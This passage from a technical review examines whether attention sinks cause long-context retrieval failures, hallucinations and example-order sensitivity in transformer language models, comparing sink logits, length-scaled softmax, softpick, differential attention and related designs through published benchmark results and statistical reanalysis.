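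This model also has sinks, on the first token that all the documents share, and six of the layer's sixteen heads act as sinks. That token's share of the output rose from 0.21 to 0.35, while the share of the other documents' content rose from 0.28 to 0.87. (The shares don't add up to one because the parts point in different directions.) The text of wrong documents therefore displaced the relevant document more than the sink did. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can fail at long-context retrieval because of dilution, with the sink playing a minor part.

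### Why a sink logit does not cure dilution

Gollapudi and colleagues then tried several remedies. They compared them with a conventional retriever built from the same base model, which turns the query and each document into vectors and picks the closest document. These are the recall figures for the largest collections, which contained 10,000 documents for MS MARCO and HotpotQA and 8,607 for Natural Questions:

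| Model | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sink logit | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Scores scaled with the logarithm of the collection size | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Shortlist of 256 documents | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Scaling and shortlist | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Conventional retriever | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

On MS MARCO, the sink logit raised the number of correct answers from 1 to 10 out of 400. With the shortlist, the model ranks the documents by their attention scores at layer 16, and the later layers attend only to the 256 highest-ranked. This removes most of the competing documents from the softmax denominator.

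Unlike gpt-oss, which learns a sink logit for each head, Gollapudi and colleagues learned one for each layer, and during training they raised the threshold with the logarithm of a simulated collection size. They switched the term off for testing, so it could help only through what the rest of the model had learned while it was on. Switching it back on raised recall only from 2.5 to 2.8. Because they added the term to a model already trained with ordinary softmax, the experiment doesn't show how well a model trained from scratch with sink logits would retrieve.

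There is little reason to expect a sink logit to improve retrieval much, because it leaves the ratios between tokens' weights unchanged, even if it grows with the length of the input. Suppose one token among 100,000 is relevant and scores 8 higher than each of the others. Without a sink logit, it gets 2.9 per cent of the weight and the others share 97.1 per cent. If a sink logit takes half of the total, those shares fall to 1.45 and 48.55 per cent. A sink logit can therefore reduce the output of a head that fails to pick out the relevant token, but it can't help the head find that token.

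### Scaling scores with the length of the input

Multiplying the scores does change the ratio. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed the rule

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{e^{(c\log n)\,x_{t,s}}}{\sum_{j} e^{(c\log n)\,x_{t,j}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens to attend to and $c$ is a learned number for each head. If one token's score exceeds all the others by $m$, its weight is about

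$$\frac{1}{1+n^{\,1-cm}}$$

When $m$ is greater than $1/c$, the exponent is negative, so the weight approaches 1 as the input grows. When $m$ is smaller, the weight still falls towards zero, but more slowly than under ordinary softmax.

For example, if $c$ is set so that the rule matches ordinary softmax at 1,000 tokens, a token with a margin of 8 has a weight of 0.75 at that length. At 100,000 tokens, its weight is 0.029 with softmax and 0.86 with scaling. If the margin is 5, the weight falls from 0.13 to 0.0015 with softmax and to 0.04 with scaling.

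Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm by training a model of 162 million parameters to learn a separate multiplier for every number of tokens from 1 to 1,024. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Nakanishi then trained models with the scaling built in, again on inputs of 1,024 tokens, and fine-tuned them to answer questions. In needle tests with 1,000 samples for each depth and length, the scaled model retrieved fairly accurately from inputs about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model failed beyond short inputs. At 8,000 tokens, even the ordinary model's best heads gave the needle almost no attention.

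These tests don't separate the effect of dilution from that of length extension. Before running them, Nakanishi multiplied the base of the rotary encoding by 50 without further training, which made the ordinary model worse even on short inputs. The scaled model degraded much less. Log-length scaling still produces positive weights that sum to one, and it gives a head no new way to output almost nothing. Nakanishi doesn't report sink mass, but a model evidently doesn't need an output gate to be less affected by a sudden change in position encoding, which also matters for interpreting Qiu and colleagues' result.

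The experiments also show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee better retrieval. Adding a learned constant to the multiplier, making it $c\log n + b$, gave the lowest training loss of all the versions but clearly worse retrieval than scaling without the constant. Switching a trained softmax model to the new rule helped, but less than using the rule from the start.

Scaling still recovered much of the lost recall in Gollapudi and colleagues' tests, which don't depend on position encoding, but it didn't restore attention to normal. With 10,000 documents, the relevant document received 1.9 per cent of the retrieval heads' attention, about eleven times as much as without scaling. Scaling made its scores rise as the collection grew, but the other documents' scores rose even more, because scaling also magnifies the scores of wrong documents that resemble the right one.

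LIMIT, a test on unfamiliar material, gave a similar ranking. It consists of short biographies that list what each person likes, with queries such as "Who likes Joshua trees?" With 46 biographies, the model with a sink logit answered 25 per cent of queries correctly, compared with 35 per cent for the unmodified model and 50 per cent for the model with scaling. With 10,000 biographies, the sink-logit and unmodified models scored almost zero, and scaling alone reached 1.3 per cent. Scaling combined with a shortlist reached 13.5 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the conventional retriever.

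### Softpick and other unnormalised designs

Softpick removes the sink completely and can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so it ought to do well at retrieval if either problem is serious. Zuhri and colleagues tested it on finding a passkey in filler text, using models trained on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Input length | Softmax | Softpick | Rectified softmax that still sums to one |
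|---|---|---|---|
| 890 | 95.5 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| 1,983 | 97.0 | 91.0 | 68.0 |
| 3,075 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 57.5 |
| 4,167 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 24.5 |
| 4,986 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Softpick was slightly worse than softmax at three of the five lengths and slightly better at one. If sinks caused most of the softmax model's misses, a model without sinks should have done clearly better. But softpick also weakens an attention head's output in long inputs, which could cancel the benefit of removing the sink.

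The rectified version can also give irrelevant tokens zero weight, but it did much worse than either, so sparse attention evidently isn't enough for good retrieval. Another version, apparently softpick with attention scores scaled by length, scored 87.0 at 3,075 tokens but only 55.0 at 4,167.

Unlike the models in the YaRN result, those in the last row had not been extended, and all of them failed completely on inputs well past the training length. Removing the sink may make a model easier to extend, but it doesn't by itself make the model work on much longer inputs.

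There is less relevant evidence on sigmoid attention. Fu, Song and colleagues tested it at 340 million parameters and only on short benchmarks. The closest of these to retrieval is LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Sigmoid attention was slightly less accurate than softmax on LAMBADA (32.8 vs 33.3 per cent) but had slightly better perplexity (36.8 vs 38.0). The passages are far too short to show whether sigmoid attention would help or hurt retrieval in a long document.

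Stick-breaking attention, a related design, has done better on long inputs. It starts with the most recent token and gives each token a fraction of the attention left over, so the weights can sum to less than one. In *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention* (2024), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens beat a matching softmax model on RULER overall. It kept finding needles in inputs of up to 16k tokens, where the softmax model's accuracy dropped sharply. The softmax model also traced variable assignments poorly, even at its training length of 4,096 tokens.

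Stick-breaking attention replaces the rotary position encoding as well as softmax, since working backwards from the latest token already encodes token order. The softmax model needed rescaled rotary positions in the longer tests. The softmax model's failure at 16k could therefore have the same cause as the baseline's failure after YaRN, but that cause can't explain the variable-tracing result at 4,096 tokens.

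## Answers and summaries that contradict the given text

A model can find the right passage in a document and still misreport it. Among the designs that remove or shrink the sink, only differential attention seems to have a published test of contextual hallucination against a matched softmax baseline. *Differential Transformer* reports this test on the same two 3-billion-parameter models as its 4,096-token needle tests.

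Both models summarised news articles from three datasets and answered questions about supplied documents from three others, with 100 items per dataset. The test covers cases where the input contains the correct facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each output with a reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was accurate and free of hallucinations. The scores are the shares of outputs that passed:

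| Dataset | Task | Softmax | Differential | Gain | Standard error of the gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | summary | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.070 | 1.3 |
| CNN/DM | summary | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.068 | 1.3 |
| MultiNews | summary of several articles | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.069 | 2.7 |
| Qasper | questions, one document | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.066 | 1.7 |
| HotpotQA | questions, several documents | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.069 | 1.4 |
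| 2WikiMQA | questions, several documents | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.066 | 1.1 |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.028 | 3.9 |

The last two columns are not from the paper, which gives no margins of error for these scores. They are a separate calculation that treats the two models' results as independent samples. For pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{100} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}$$

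Only the MultiNews gain exceeds two standard errors. But all six results are gains, and their average is nearly four standard errors, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

This calculation may be too cautious, since both models presumably worked on the same documents. In that case, the standard error depends on how often the verdicts on the two models differed. If they differed on only 20 of the 100 XSum documents, the 9-point gain would be about two standard errors instead of 1.3.

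As in the needle tests, a bigger uncertainty comes from having only one trained model of each design. Nobody has measured how much scores on this test vary between training runs. If retraining a model with a new seed typically moved its average score by 4 points, the 11-point gap would be less than two standard errors.

### What the verdicts measure

An output can contradict the given text without inventing anything. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and the documents give the birthplaces of both the director and the lead actor. A model that names a town found nowhere in the documents has invented an answer. A model that gives the actor's birthplace has used the wrong fact from the documents, and one that replies "the text doesn't say" has missed the director's birthplace. All three answers are inaccurate, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which kind of error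 became rarer.

The test is also weak evidence of whether a model will invent an answer when the text contains none. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, generated documents from a database of made-up facts so that answers could be scored exactly without a judge. Of the 33 models tested, some were very good at finding facts in the documents but still fabricated others. A design could therefore make a model better at finding facts without making it fabricate less, or the reverse.

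Shorter summaries could account for nearly all of the MultiNews gain, even if each claim were no more reliable. If each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a summary with eight claims is free of errors 43 per cent of the time, and one with five claims 59 per cent of the time. A judge might mark down a shorter summary for leaving things out, but the scores alone can't rule this explanation out.

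If GPT-4o gave the wrong verdict on a random 10 per cent of each model's outputs, the measured gap would be a fifth smaller than the true one. A systematic preference for one model's style would be worse, because it could create a gap where none exists. *Differential Transformer* cites earlier studies in which this kind of judging agreed fairly well with human annotators, but Roig cites work that documents 12 biases in language-model judges, including one related to verbosity. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from the company Vectara, reports that giving a judge examples of hallucinations labelled by people substantially improves automated evaluation. A second judge or a human check of these 1,200 outputs would help.

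The differential model leads by only 0.8 points on general benchmarks, so the 11-point gain looks more specific to using a supplied text, which fits the needle results.

*Differential Transformer* suggests that the model focuses better on essential information, and cites a 2024 paper that attributes hallucination to misallocated attention. That paper studies models that describe images. The explanation is plausible for text too, but the test doesn't show that the gain is related to the sink, because there are no sink measurements for the two attention maps.

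### Missing tests for the other designs

No comparable test seems to exist for output gates, sink logits or sigmoid attention. Qiu and colleagues tested output gates on perplexity, general benchmarks and long-context tasks. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) compares 1-billion-parameter language models on five sets of science and common-sense questions, none of which measures faithfulness to a supplied document. Ye and colleagues report loss, training stability and activation sizes for the second version of differential attention, but no hallucination results. This version differs enough from the original that the 11-point gain may not carry over.

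Leaderboards can't establish whether removing attention sinks reduces these errors. Vectara has tracked hallucination rates since 2023, and a copy of its older leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists 2.4 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, which has sink logits, and 2.2 per cent for Qwen3-14B, which uses ordinary softmax. The two models differ in almost everything else, so their similar rates are no evidence against sink logits. The Qwen3-14B result does show that an ordinary softmax model can have a low hallucination rate in short summaries.

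In the later paper *Differential Multimodal Transformers*, Li, Hoang and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether differential attention reduces hallucination in a model that takes both images and text. They fine-tuned Google's 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma. Their only test of hallucination was a needle task with images, in which the model had to say which quarter of a picture matched a caption. The fine-tuned softmax model was right 30.42 per cent of the time and the model with differential attention 34.72 per cent, while guessing would give 25 per cent. With 200 samples, that gap is less than one standard error. The model with differential attention scored slightly lower on a general test of questions about images, at 51.91 compared with 53.21.

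The modified model didn't really use differential attention either. To stay close to the pretrained weights, the team used the same queries and keys for both maps, which gives

$$a_{t,s} - \lambda\, a_{t,s} = (1-\lambda)\, a_{t,s}$$

This is the original softmax map scaled down, and the normalisation that follows scales the output back up. As long as $\lambda$ stays below 1, the subtraction cancels no noise and leaves the sink's share of attention unchanged. The model is then a softmax model with extra normalisation and, in this comparison, a different feed-forward layer.

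### Sink scores as a warning sign

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built SinkProbe, a hallucination detector for ordinary softmax models. For each head, it computes the average attention that each token receives from later tokens and keeps the few highest values. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples which values tend to go with wrong answers.

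Tests of SinkProbe covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SinkProbe did best in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with scores between about 0.76 and 0.90.

Attention patterns clearly contain information about errors, but sinks may not be special. Most of SinkProbe's leads over the next-best detector were around 0.01 or less, often smaller than the variation between different splits of the data. One rival, Lookback Lens, compares attention to the prompt with attention to the text generated so far. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the two detectors scored:

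| Model | Lookback Lens | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.776 | 0.798 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.783 | 0.790 |

Of the seven datasets, SQuAD 2.0 comes closest to testing for answers that contradict the given text. Several of the others test math problem-solving or recall of facts from memory, where a wrong answer needn't contradict anything in the prompt.

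The "sinks" that SinkProbe detects also include tokens other than the first. The highest-scoring token is usually the start marker, which already gives a strong signal. But detection improved markedly when the classifier received two to five values per head, and the lower-ranked tokens often came from the model's own answer. Binkowski and colleagues argue that the signal comes mainly from heavily attended tokens with long value vectors. They base this on the size of the attention outputs, which differed most between hallucinated and correct answers in many of the layers most important to the classifier.

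If the warning sign is a head that reads a lot from a few tokens, removing first-token sinks might not affect it. A head with a first-token sink does nearly the opposite, using a first token with a short value vector to output nothing.

Binkowski and colleagues describe the signal as correlational and call for experiments that manipulate sinks. Until those are done, a third factor could explain the link. For example, difficult questions may lead to longer answers, and Sok and colleagues found that a very similar sink score falls as the text gets longer. A detector could then predict errors well by picking up length or difficulty.

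### Errors that follow punctuation

In a study of models that describe images, *SAGE*, Shukla and Kira (2026) report that 88.4 per cent of hallucination errors occurred within five tokens after a sink token. They identified sink tokens from a fixed list rather than by measuring attention. The list consisted of punctuation marks and the words "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet", chosen on the grounds that such tokens often attract a lot of attention.

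Interpreting the 88.4 per cent requires knowing how often correctly named objects also appear within five tokens after a comma or an "and", which Shukla and Kira don't report. In a list such as "a cup, a plate and a fork", both the plate and the fork meet this condition. Captions also tend to name the most obvious objects first, before any punctuation, which would make later objects look riskier even if attention played no part.

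In the four uncorrected captions that Shukla and Kira print, roughly 31 per cent of the words, excluding the listed tokens, come within five words after a listed token. If that were typical, 88.4 per cent would be a strong association. But the corrected captions drop nine objects, such as a tram, a party hat and a dog, and only two of the nine come within five words of a listed token. Four hand-picked examples can't refute a figure from a larger sample, and they may have counted from the start of a phrase instead of from the noun. Still, the figure evidently depends a good deal on the counting method.

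*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) has a more informative comparison because it reports error rates at different levels of attention. It sorts the object words in 500 captions by how strongly the model attended to the image when it produced them. In the group with the weakest attention, about 28 per cent of the words named objects that weren't in the image, compared with 9 to 12 per cent in the groups with stronger attention.

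That study used attention scores from before the softmax. A sink lowers other tokens' weights after the softmax but doesn't directly lower their scores, so a sink alone can't explain the weak attention to the image.

Shukla and Kira also used the listed tokens to correct errors. Whenever the model produces one of these tokens, their method compares the image regions the model attends to with the regions that most influenced the words it has just written, then sharpens or broadens the attention accordingly. With this method, 21.3 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 39.4 per cent when the correction ran every 10 tokens.

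The timing evidently matters, but commas and conjunctions also mark the ends of phrases, which are sensible places to check a description whether or not those tokens attract attention. A fairer control would intervene at phrase boundaries without a listed token. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) criticises similar reasoning in work that increases attention to the image, where researchers often treat a fall in hallucination as proof that too little attention to the image caused the hallucination.

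The cause of hallucination may lie outside the attention weights. *Focus Matters* (2026) examines the part of such models that processes the image, and finds that hallucination is particularly sensitive to the value vectors of tokens that receive little attention. Replacing or neutralising those vectors reduced hallucination while mostly preserving correct descriptions. This source of error is distinct from sinks, which are the tokens that receive the most attention.

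### Putting the context into the sink

If attention to the first token is wasted, one could remove the sink or give that token something useful to contribute. In *SINKTRACK*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) tried the second approach on trained models, without further training. They first replaced the first token's value vector with an average of the context, and the models produced meaningless text. This would be expected if many heads output almost nothing by attending to a first token with a short value vector.

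The final method makes a smaller change. At every fifth layer, the first token attends to the prompt or the image features, while all other tokens attend as usual. This happens once, before the model starts generating text, and the result stays in the cache. The model's attention to the first token hardly changes, so the sink remains, but it now contains some information from the context.

The headline result is a gain of 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. The comparison is with a prompt that tells the model to think step by step, and that prompt made the model much worse. These are the accuracies on all of SQuAD 2.0 and on QuAC, a set of conversations about a text:

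| Model and dataset | Direct question | Step-by-step prompt | SinkTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD 2.0 | 78.69 | 58.19 | 79.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SQuAD 2.0 | 80.97 | 77.39 | 81.04 |
| MiniCPM3 4B, SQuAD 2.0 | 62.93 | 63.63 | 62.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuAC | 52.45 | 46.95 | 53.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, QuAC | 49.47 | 36.48 | 50.25 |
| MiniCPM3 4B, QuAC | 47.17 | 37.68 | 47.29 |

Compared with simply asking the question, Llama gains 1.1 points on SQuAD 2.0. The other differences range from a 0.2-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. For Qwen on SQuAD 2.0, accuracy rose by 0.07 points, while macro-F1, another measure of answer quality, fell from 33.39 to 29.63.

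On POPE, a test of whether models claim to see objects that aren't in a picture, SinkTrack beat the better of the two prompts by 0.4 to 1.8 points in three of the four models. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, it raised accuracy from 64.58 to 77.69 per cent. That model scored 53.23 per cent when asked directly, barely better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so part of the gain may come from fixing a problem with how the model answers.

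These results show that errors can fall slightly while the sink stays in place. Liu and colleagues didn't free any attention for other tokens, so the improvement can't come from giving the relevant text more attention. The attention on the sink may still have been wasted before, since the same weight now brings in some of the context. Filling the first token with unrelated text of the same length would help show whether the context itself matters or whether any change to the first token has a similar effect.

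## Learning from examples in the prompt and sensitivity to their order

In many-shot learning, a model learns from the thousands of solved examples that a long context can hold. *Differential Transformer* compares softmax and differential attention on many-shot classification, where each example is a short text with its label. It also measures how much each model's accuracy depends on the order of the examples.

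### Thousands of labelled examples

The tests run the paper's matched pair of 3-billion-parameter models, after their extension to 64k tokens, on four datasets. In TREC and TREC-fine, the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, using 6 broad classes in the first and 50 narrow ones in the second. Banking-77 has 77 kinds of customer query, and Clinic-150 has 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant. The prompt starts with one example and grows until it fills the 64k tokens, which takes roughly 2,500 to 3,000 examples. Constrained decoding limits the model to valid labels, so it can't lose points for wording a right answer differently.

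The differential model was more accurate on all four datasets, leading by 5.2 to 21.6 points in average accuracy. *Differential Transformer* marks these averages where each accuracy curve has levelled off, so more examples would probably not have closed the gap.

The same design leads by only 0.8 points on ordinary benchmarks, so a general improvement can't easily explain leads this large. The needle tests with distractors resemble this task more closely. A model can label a new text by finding the most similar examples and copying their labels, and similar examples with other labels then act as distractors. In a Clinic-150 prompt with 3,000 examples spread evenly over the classes, only 20 have the right label for a given text.

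As in the 64k needle test, length extension may account for part of the lead. If the softmax model adapted less well to the longer context, it would use a very long list of examples poorly with or without a sink. About 200 examples of this size fit into the original training length of 4,096 tokens, so running the unextended models on up to 200 examples would show whether the lead remains without length extension.

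### Shuffling the same examples

In the order test, both models receive the same examples, shuffled with different random seeds. On TREC, the test uses two arrangements. One is fully random, with ten seeds. The other alternates between classes so that each appears evenly throughout the prompt, apparently with about 30 seeds. An appendix repeats the random arrangement on all four datasets, with ten seeds each.

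The paper plots accuracy for every seed and marks the gap between the best and worst. On TREC, it calls the softmax model's gap "huge", while the differential model's gap is much smaller in both arrangements. The differential model's accuracy varied less than the softmax model's on all four datasets.

The order of the examples in a prompt can severely affect accuracy. *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the examples lowered accuracy on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels, from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The gap between the best and worst orderings is a crude measure of this sensitivity, and it can shrink for reasons that have little to do with order.

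### What the gap depends on

One influence on order sensitivity is the number of possible orders. *Batch-ICL* (2024) tried every order of two to five SST-2 examples. The worst order performed close to chance regardless of model size, while the best improved markedly as examples were added. The paper attributes this improvement to the increase in possible orders, from 2 with two examples to 120 with five. With thousands of examples, there are too many orders to try, so the "worst order" is only the worst of those tested.

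If accuracy varies between orders with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and roughly follows a bell curve, the expected gap is $3.1\sigma$ for 10 orders, $4.1\sigma$ for 30 and $5.0\sigma$ for 100. The alternating arrangement would therefore show a gap about a third wider than the random one even if order mattered equally in both. The comparison between the two models is fair because both get the same number of orders, but with only ten orders, two models with the same $\sigma$ would show gaps that differ by a factor of two or more about one time in 20. Because the results agree across four datasets, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

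Accuracy also affects the gap between the best and worst orders, because a model near 100 per cent has little room to vary. Suppose the best and worst orders raise and lower the log-odds of a right answer by 0.5. A model that averages around 60 per cent then ranges from 47.6 to 71.2 per cent, a gap of about 24 points. One that averages around 90 per cent ranges from 84.5 to 93.7 per cent, a gap of about 9 points, although order affects both models equally on the log-odds scale. The differential model was 5 to 22 points more accurate in the many-shot test, so its gap should be somewhat narrower for that reason alone. Comparing the models at numbers of examples that give them equal accuracy would remove this effect.

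The order test also shuffles only one set of examples per dataset, and order might matter more or less with another set. *Enhancing In-Context Learning via Implicit Demonstration Augmentation* (2024), which tests a different remedy, drew ten sets of twelve SST-2 examples and shuffled each set ten times. That design separates the variation due to order from the variation due to the choice of examples.

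### Two follow-ups from one group

Cang and colleagues ran the same tests on DINT, which adds a third term so that the weights sum to one again, and on Shared DIFF, which builds the two maps from shared matrices. They used the same model size, context length and datasets. These are the leads in average accuracy over the original differential design, in points:

| Dataset | DINT | Shared DIFF |
|---|---|---|
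| TREC | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| TREC-fine | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Banking-77 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Clinic-150 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Cang and colleagues report that on TREC, DINT's accuracy fluctuates less with order than the original's in both arrangements. For Shared DIFF, they report 34 per cent less fluctuation in the random arrangement and 42 per cent less in the alternating one, but they don't define fluctuation. If it means the gap between the best and worst accuracy, and they also used ten random orders, chance alone would produce a 34 per cent difference fairly often. The caption of the Shared DIFF chart still names DINT, so it is not certain which model the chart shows.

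Neither order test includes an ordinary softmax model, so these results can't confirm the original finding. The group may not have trained the original differential model itself, because the needle and attention scores that both papers list for it exactly match the 2024 figures, and so do the losses. If the many-shot baseline also comes from the 2024 paper, differences in data or set-up between the two laboratories could account for leads of 2 to 4 points.

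Repeating the differential attention experiments independently is expensive. The original weights were not public when Kong and colleagues studied the method, so they had to train their own model. They also report that DEX, their add-on for existing models, improves in-context learning. But DEX keeps a single softmax map per head, so that result doesn't show whether subtracting one map from another makes a model less sensitive to the order of examples.

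### Where order sensitivity comes from

*Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning* traces order sensitivity to position encodings and to the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *LLMs are Bayesian* (2025) isolates the effect of position encodings by training models from scratch that differ only in their encoding. Reordering caused a variance between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$ in models with standard encodings and about $10^{-16}$, effectively zero, in models with no position encoding. These effects are tiny compared with a fall from 90 to 50 per cent, so the experiment shows that position encodings contribute to order sensitivity but doesn't explain the large failures.

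Sink logits, output gates and differential attention all leave the causal mask and the position encoding in place. They could still change how strongly order affects the answer, but it is hard to see how the sink would cause order sensitivity. A start marker at the front of the prompt can attend only to itself, so its key and value stay the same however the examples are arranged. For a given query and given scores, it reduces the weight of every example by the same factor, early or late. Removing the sink could even make order matter more. Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks limit how much tokens blend together. If so, removing the sink could let earlier examples influence the representations of later ones more.

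Subtraction is a more direct explanation. Suppose two examples are equally relevant, but the main map gives the earlier one a weight of 0.20 and the later one 0.40. If the subtracted map gives them 0.10 and 0.35, the weights with $\lambda = 0.8$ are 0.12 and 0.12, and the later example loses its advantage. But if the subtracted map gives them 0.20 and 0.10, the weights are 0.04 and 0.32, and the later example's advantage grows from 2:1 to 8:1. Subtraction reduces order sensitivity only if both maps have learned a similar bias towards certain positions. Takahashi and colleagues found that subtraction can make image models easier to fool, so it does not always increase robustness.

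*Differential Transformer* doesn't measure attention in the order test, either on the first token or on early and late examples, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations. DINT could help distinguish them, because its extra term should return weight to any token that receives a lot of attention throughout the text, including a sink. If DINT is less sensitive to order than the original and also has the larger sink, then a smaller sink can't be what makes differential models robust. However, Cang and colleagues report no sink measurements.

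Averaging predictions over different example orders can also reduce order sensitivity, without changing the model or its attention sinks. In *LLMs are Bayesian*, averaging over $k$ orders reduced the standard deviation caused by order roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Sixteen orders would cut it to about a quarter but take sixteen times the computation.

### Loss on repeated phrases

If differential attention mainly improved the use of context, its advantage should be concentrated on text that the model can copy from earlier in the input. The 1.4-billion-parameter models allow a check, because the papers report the loss separately for tokens that complete a phrase already seen:

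| Model | All tokens | Tokens completing a repeated phrase | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.087 | 0.898 | 3.272 |
| Differential | 3.062 | 0.880 | 3.247 |
| DINT | 3.055 | 0.875 | 3.243 |
| Shared DIFF | 3.057 | 0.876 | 3.245 |

The overall loss is a weighted average of the other two columns, which implies that completions of repeated phrases make up about 8 per cent of the tokens. Loss was 0.018 lower with differential attention than with softmax on these tokens and 0.025 lower on other tokens, so repeated phrases account for only about 6 per cent of the overall reduction.

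The gain is proportionally larger on repeated phrases, but it is not specific to recall from context. These models worked with inputs of 2,048 tokens, and completing a phrase seen a few paragraphs earlier is much easier than weighing thousands of labelled examples. The small change in the table therefore does not explain the many-shot gains or count against them.

### Why few-shot benchmark scores are not enough

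Many standard benchmarks use prompts with about five solved examples, so their scores might seem to test learning from examples too. *Differential Transformer* reports such scores for its matched pair of models before the length extension. On seven benchmarks, the differential model led by 0.8 points without examples and by 1.6 points with five, which might suggest that it learned more from them.

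Nearly all of the difference comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Five examples raised the differential model's BoolQ accuracy from 60.1 to 67.2 per cent and the softmax model's from 62.9 to 65.3. On the other six benchmarks, the differential model's average lead was 1.4 points without examples and 1.5 with them. Zhao and colleagues' baseline changed by 2.9 points on BoolQ when they retrained it on different hardware.

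In most of these benchmarks, the examples show the model what an answer should look like, and the answer comes from training, so a model could do well while ignoring the content of the examples. A score for one ordering also doesn't measure how much accuracy varies with order. Two models could both score 58 per cent on one ordering, even if reordering the examples keeps one between 57 and 59 and moves the other between 45 and 70.

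Evidence on the other designs is limited, because Qiu and colleagues' benchmark scores for output gates, Ramapuram and colleagues' scores for sigmoid attention, and Wang's noise tests of sink logits don't measure order sensitivity. Sigmoid attention could be tested for order sensitivity without new training, because Ramapuram and colleagues released a matched pair of 7-billion-parameter models. These models were trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which is long enough for a prompt with a couple of hundred short examples.

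These attention variants could also be tested on examples with wrong labels. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) gives wrong answers to a growing share of the examples in the prompt. On one dataset, the score was 56.5 with clean examples. When 60 per cent of the examples had wrong answers, it fell to 42.0 if those answers were related to the question and to 26.2 if they were unrelated.

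The ability to abstain offers little protection against such errors. A mislabelled example can resemble the new question as closely as a correct one does, so a head that attends to similar examples is likely to attend to it too. Sink logits and output gates also leave the ratio between the mislabelled and correct examples' attention weights unchanged. Wang's sink logit reduced the damage from noise in a different situation, where the noise was in value vectors that heads had little need to attend to.

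## Does the sink itself cause the errors?

Differential attention and output gates change much more than the sink, so better scores with these designs don't show that the sink caused the original errors. In one of two opposing accounts of what sinks do, the sink takes attention away from useful text. If this is right, removing the sink should help a model use its context.

In the other account, the sink lets a head output almost nothing, which keeps irrelevant content out of the hidden state. If so, removing the sink would make a model worse unless heads had another way to do this, in which case little would change.

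### What a sink costs the relevant token

Let $\tilde a_{t,r}$ be the weight that a relevant token $r$ would get if the first token were not in the softmax denominator. With the first token included, the weight is

$$a_{t,r} = (1 - a_{t,1})\,\tilde a_{t,r}$$

In a given head and at a given position, the sink reduces the relevant token's weight by a fraction equal to the sink's share of attention. When no token is relevant, a large sink share keeps noise out of the head's output. The sink can do harm only when a token is relevant and the head still gives the first token a large share.

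Suppose a head is idle at 95 of 100 positions, where it puts 98 per cent of its weight on the first token. At the other five, it attends to a relevant token and puts 1 per cent on the first token. Its sink mass, averaged over all positions, is 93 per cent, but the relevant tokens lose 1 per cent of the weight to the sink. A second head that puts 47 per cent on the first token at every position has about half the sink mass, but its relevant tokens lose 47 per cent of the weight.

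Even that loss need not matter, because the sink leaves the ratios between the other tokens' weights unchanged, and the model can restore the head's output by making its value vectors 1.9 times as long. The sink does real harm only if it takes a large share of the attention at positions where the head should not abstain. Sink mass is an average over all positions, so it can't be used to tell whether this happens.

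If a sink takes attention from useful tokens, removing it should return that attention to them. In models that read both images and text, some parts of the image can act as sinks alongside the first text token. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in such models with full attention, removing an image sink sends its attention to the text sink instead of the relevant part of the image, and the answers stay nearly the same. The text sink was still there, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model has no sink at all.

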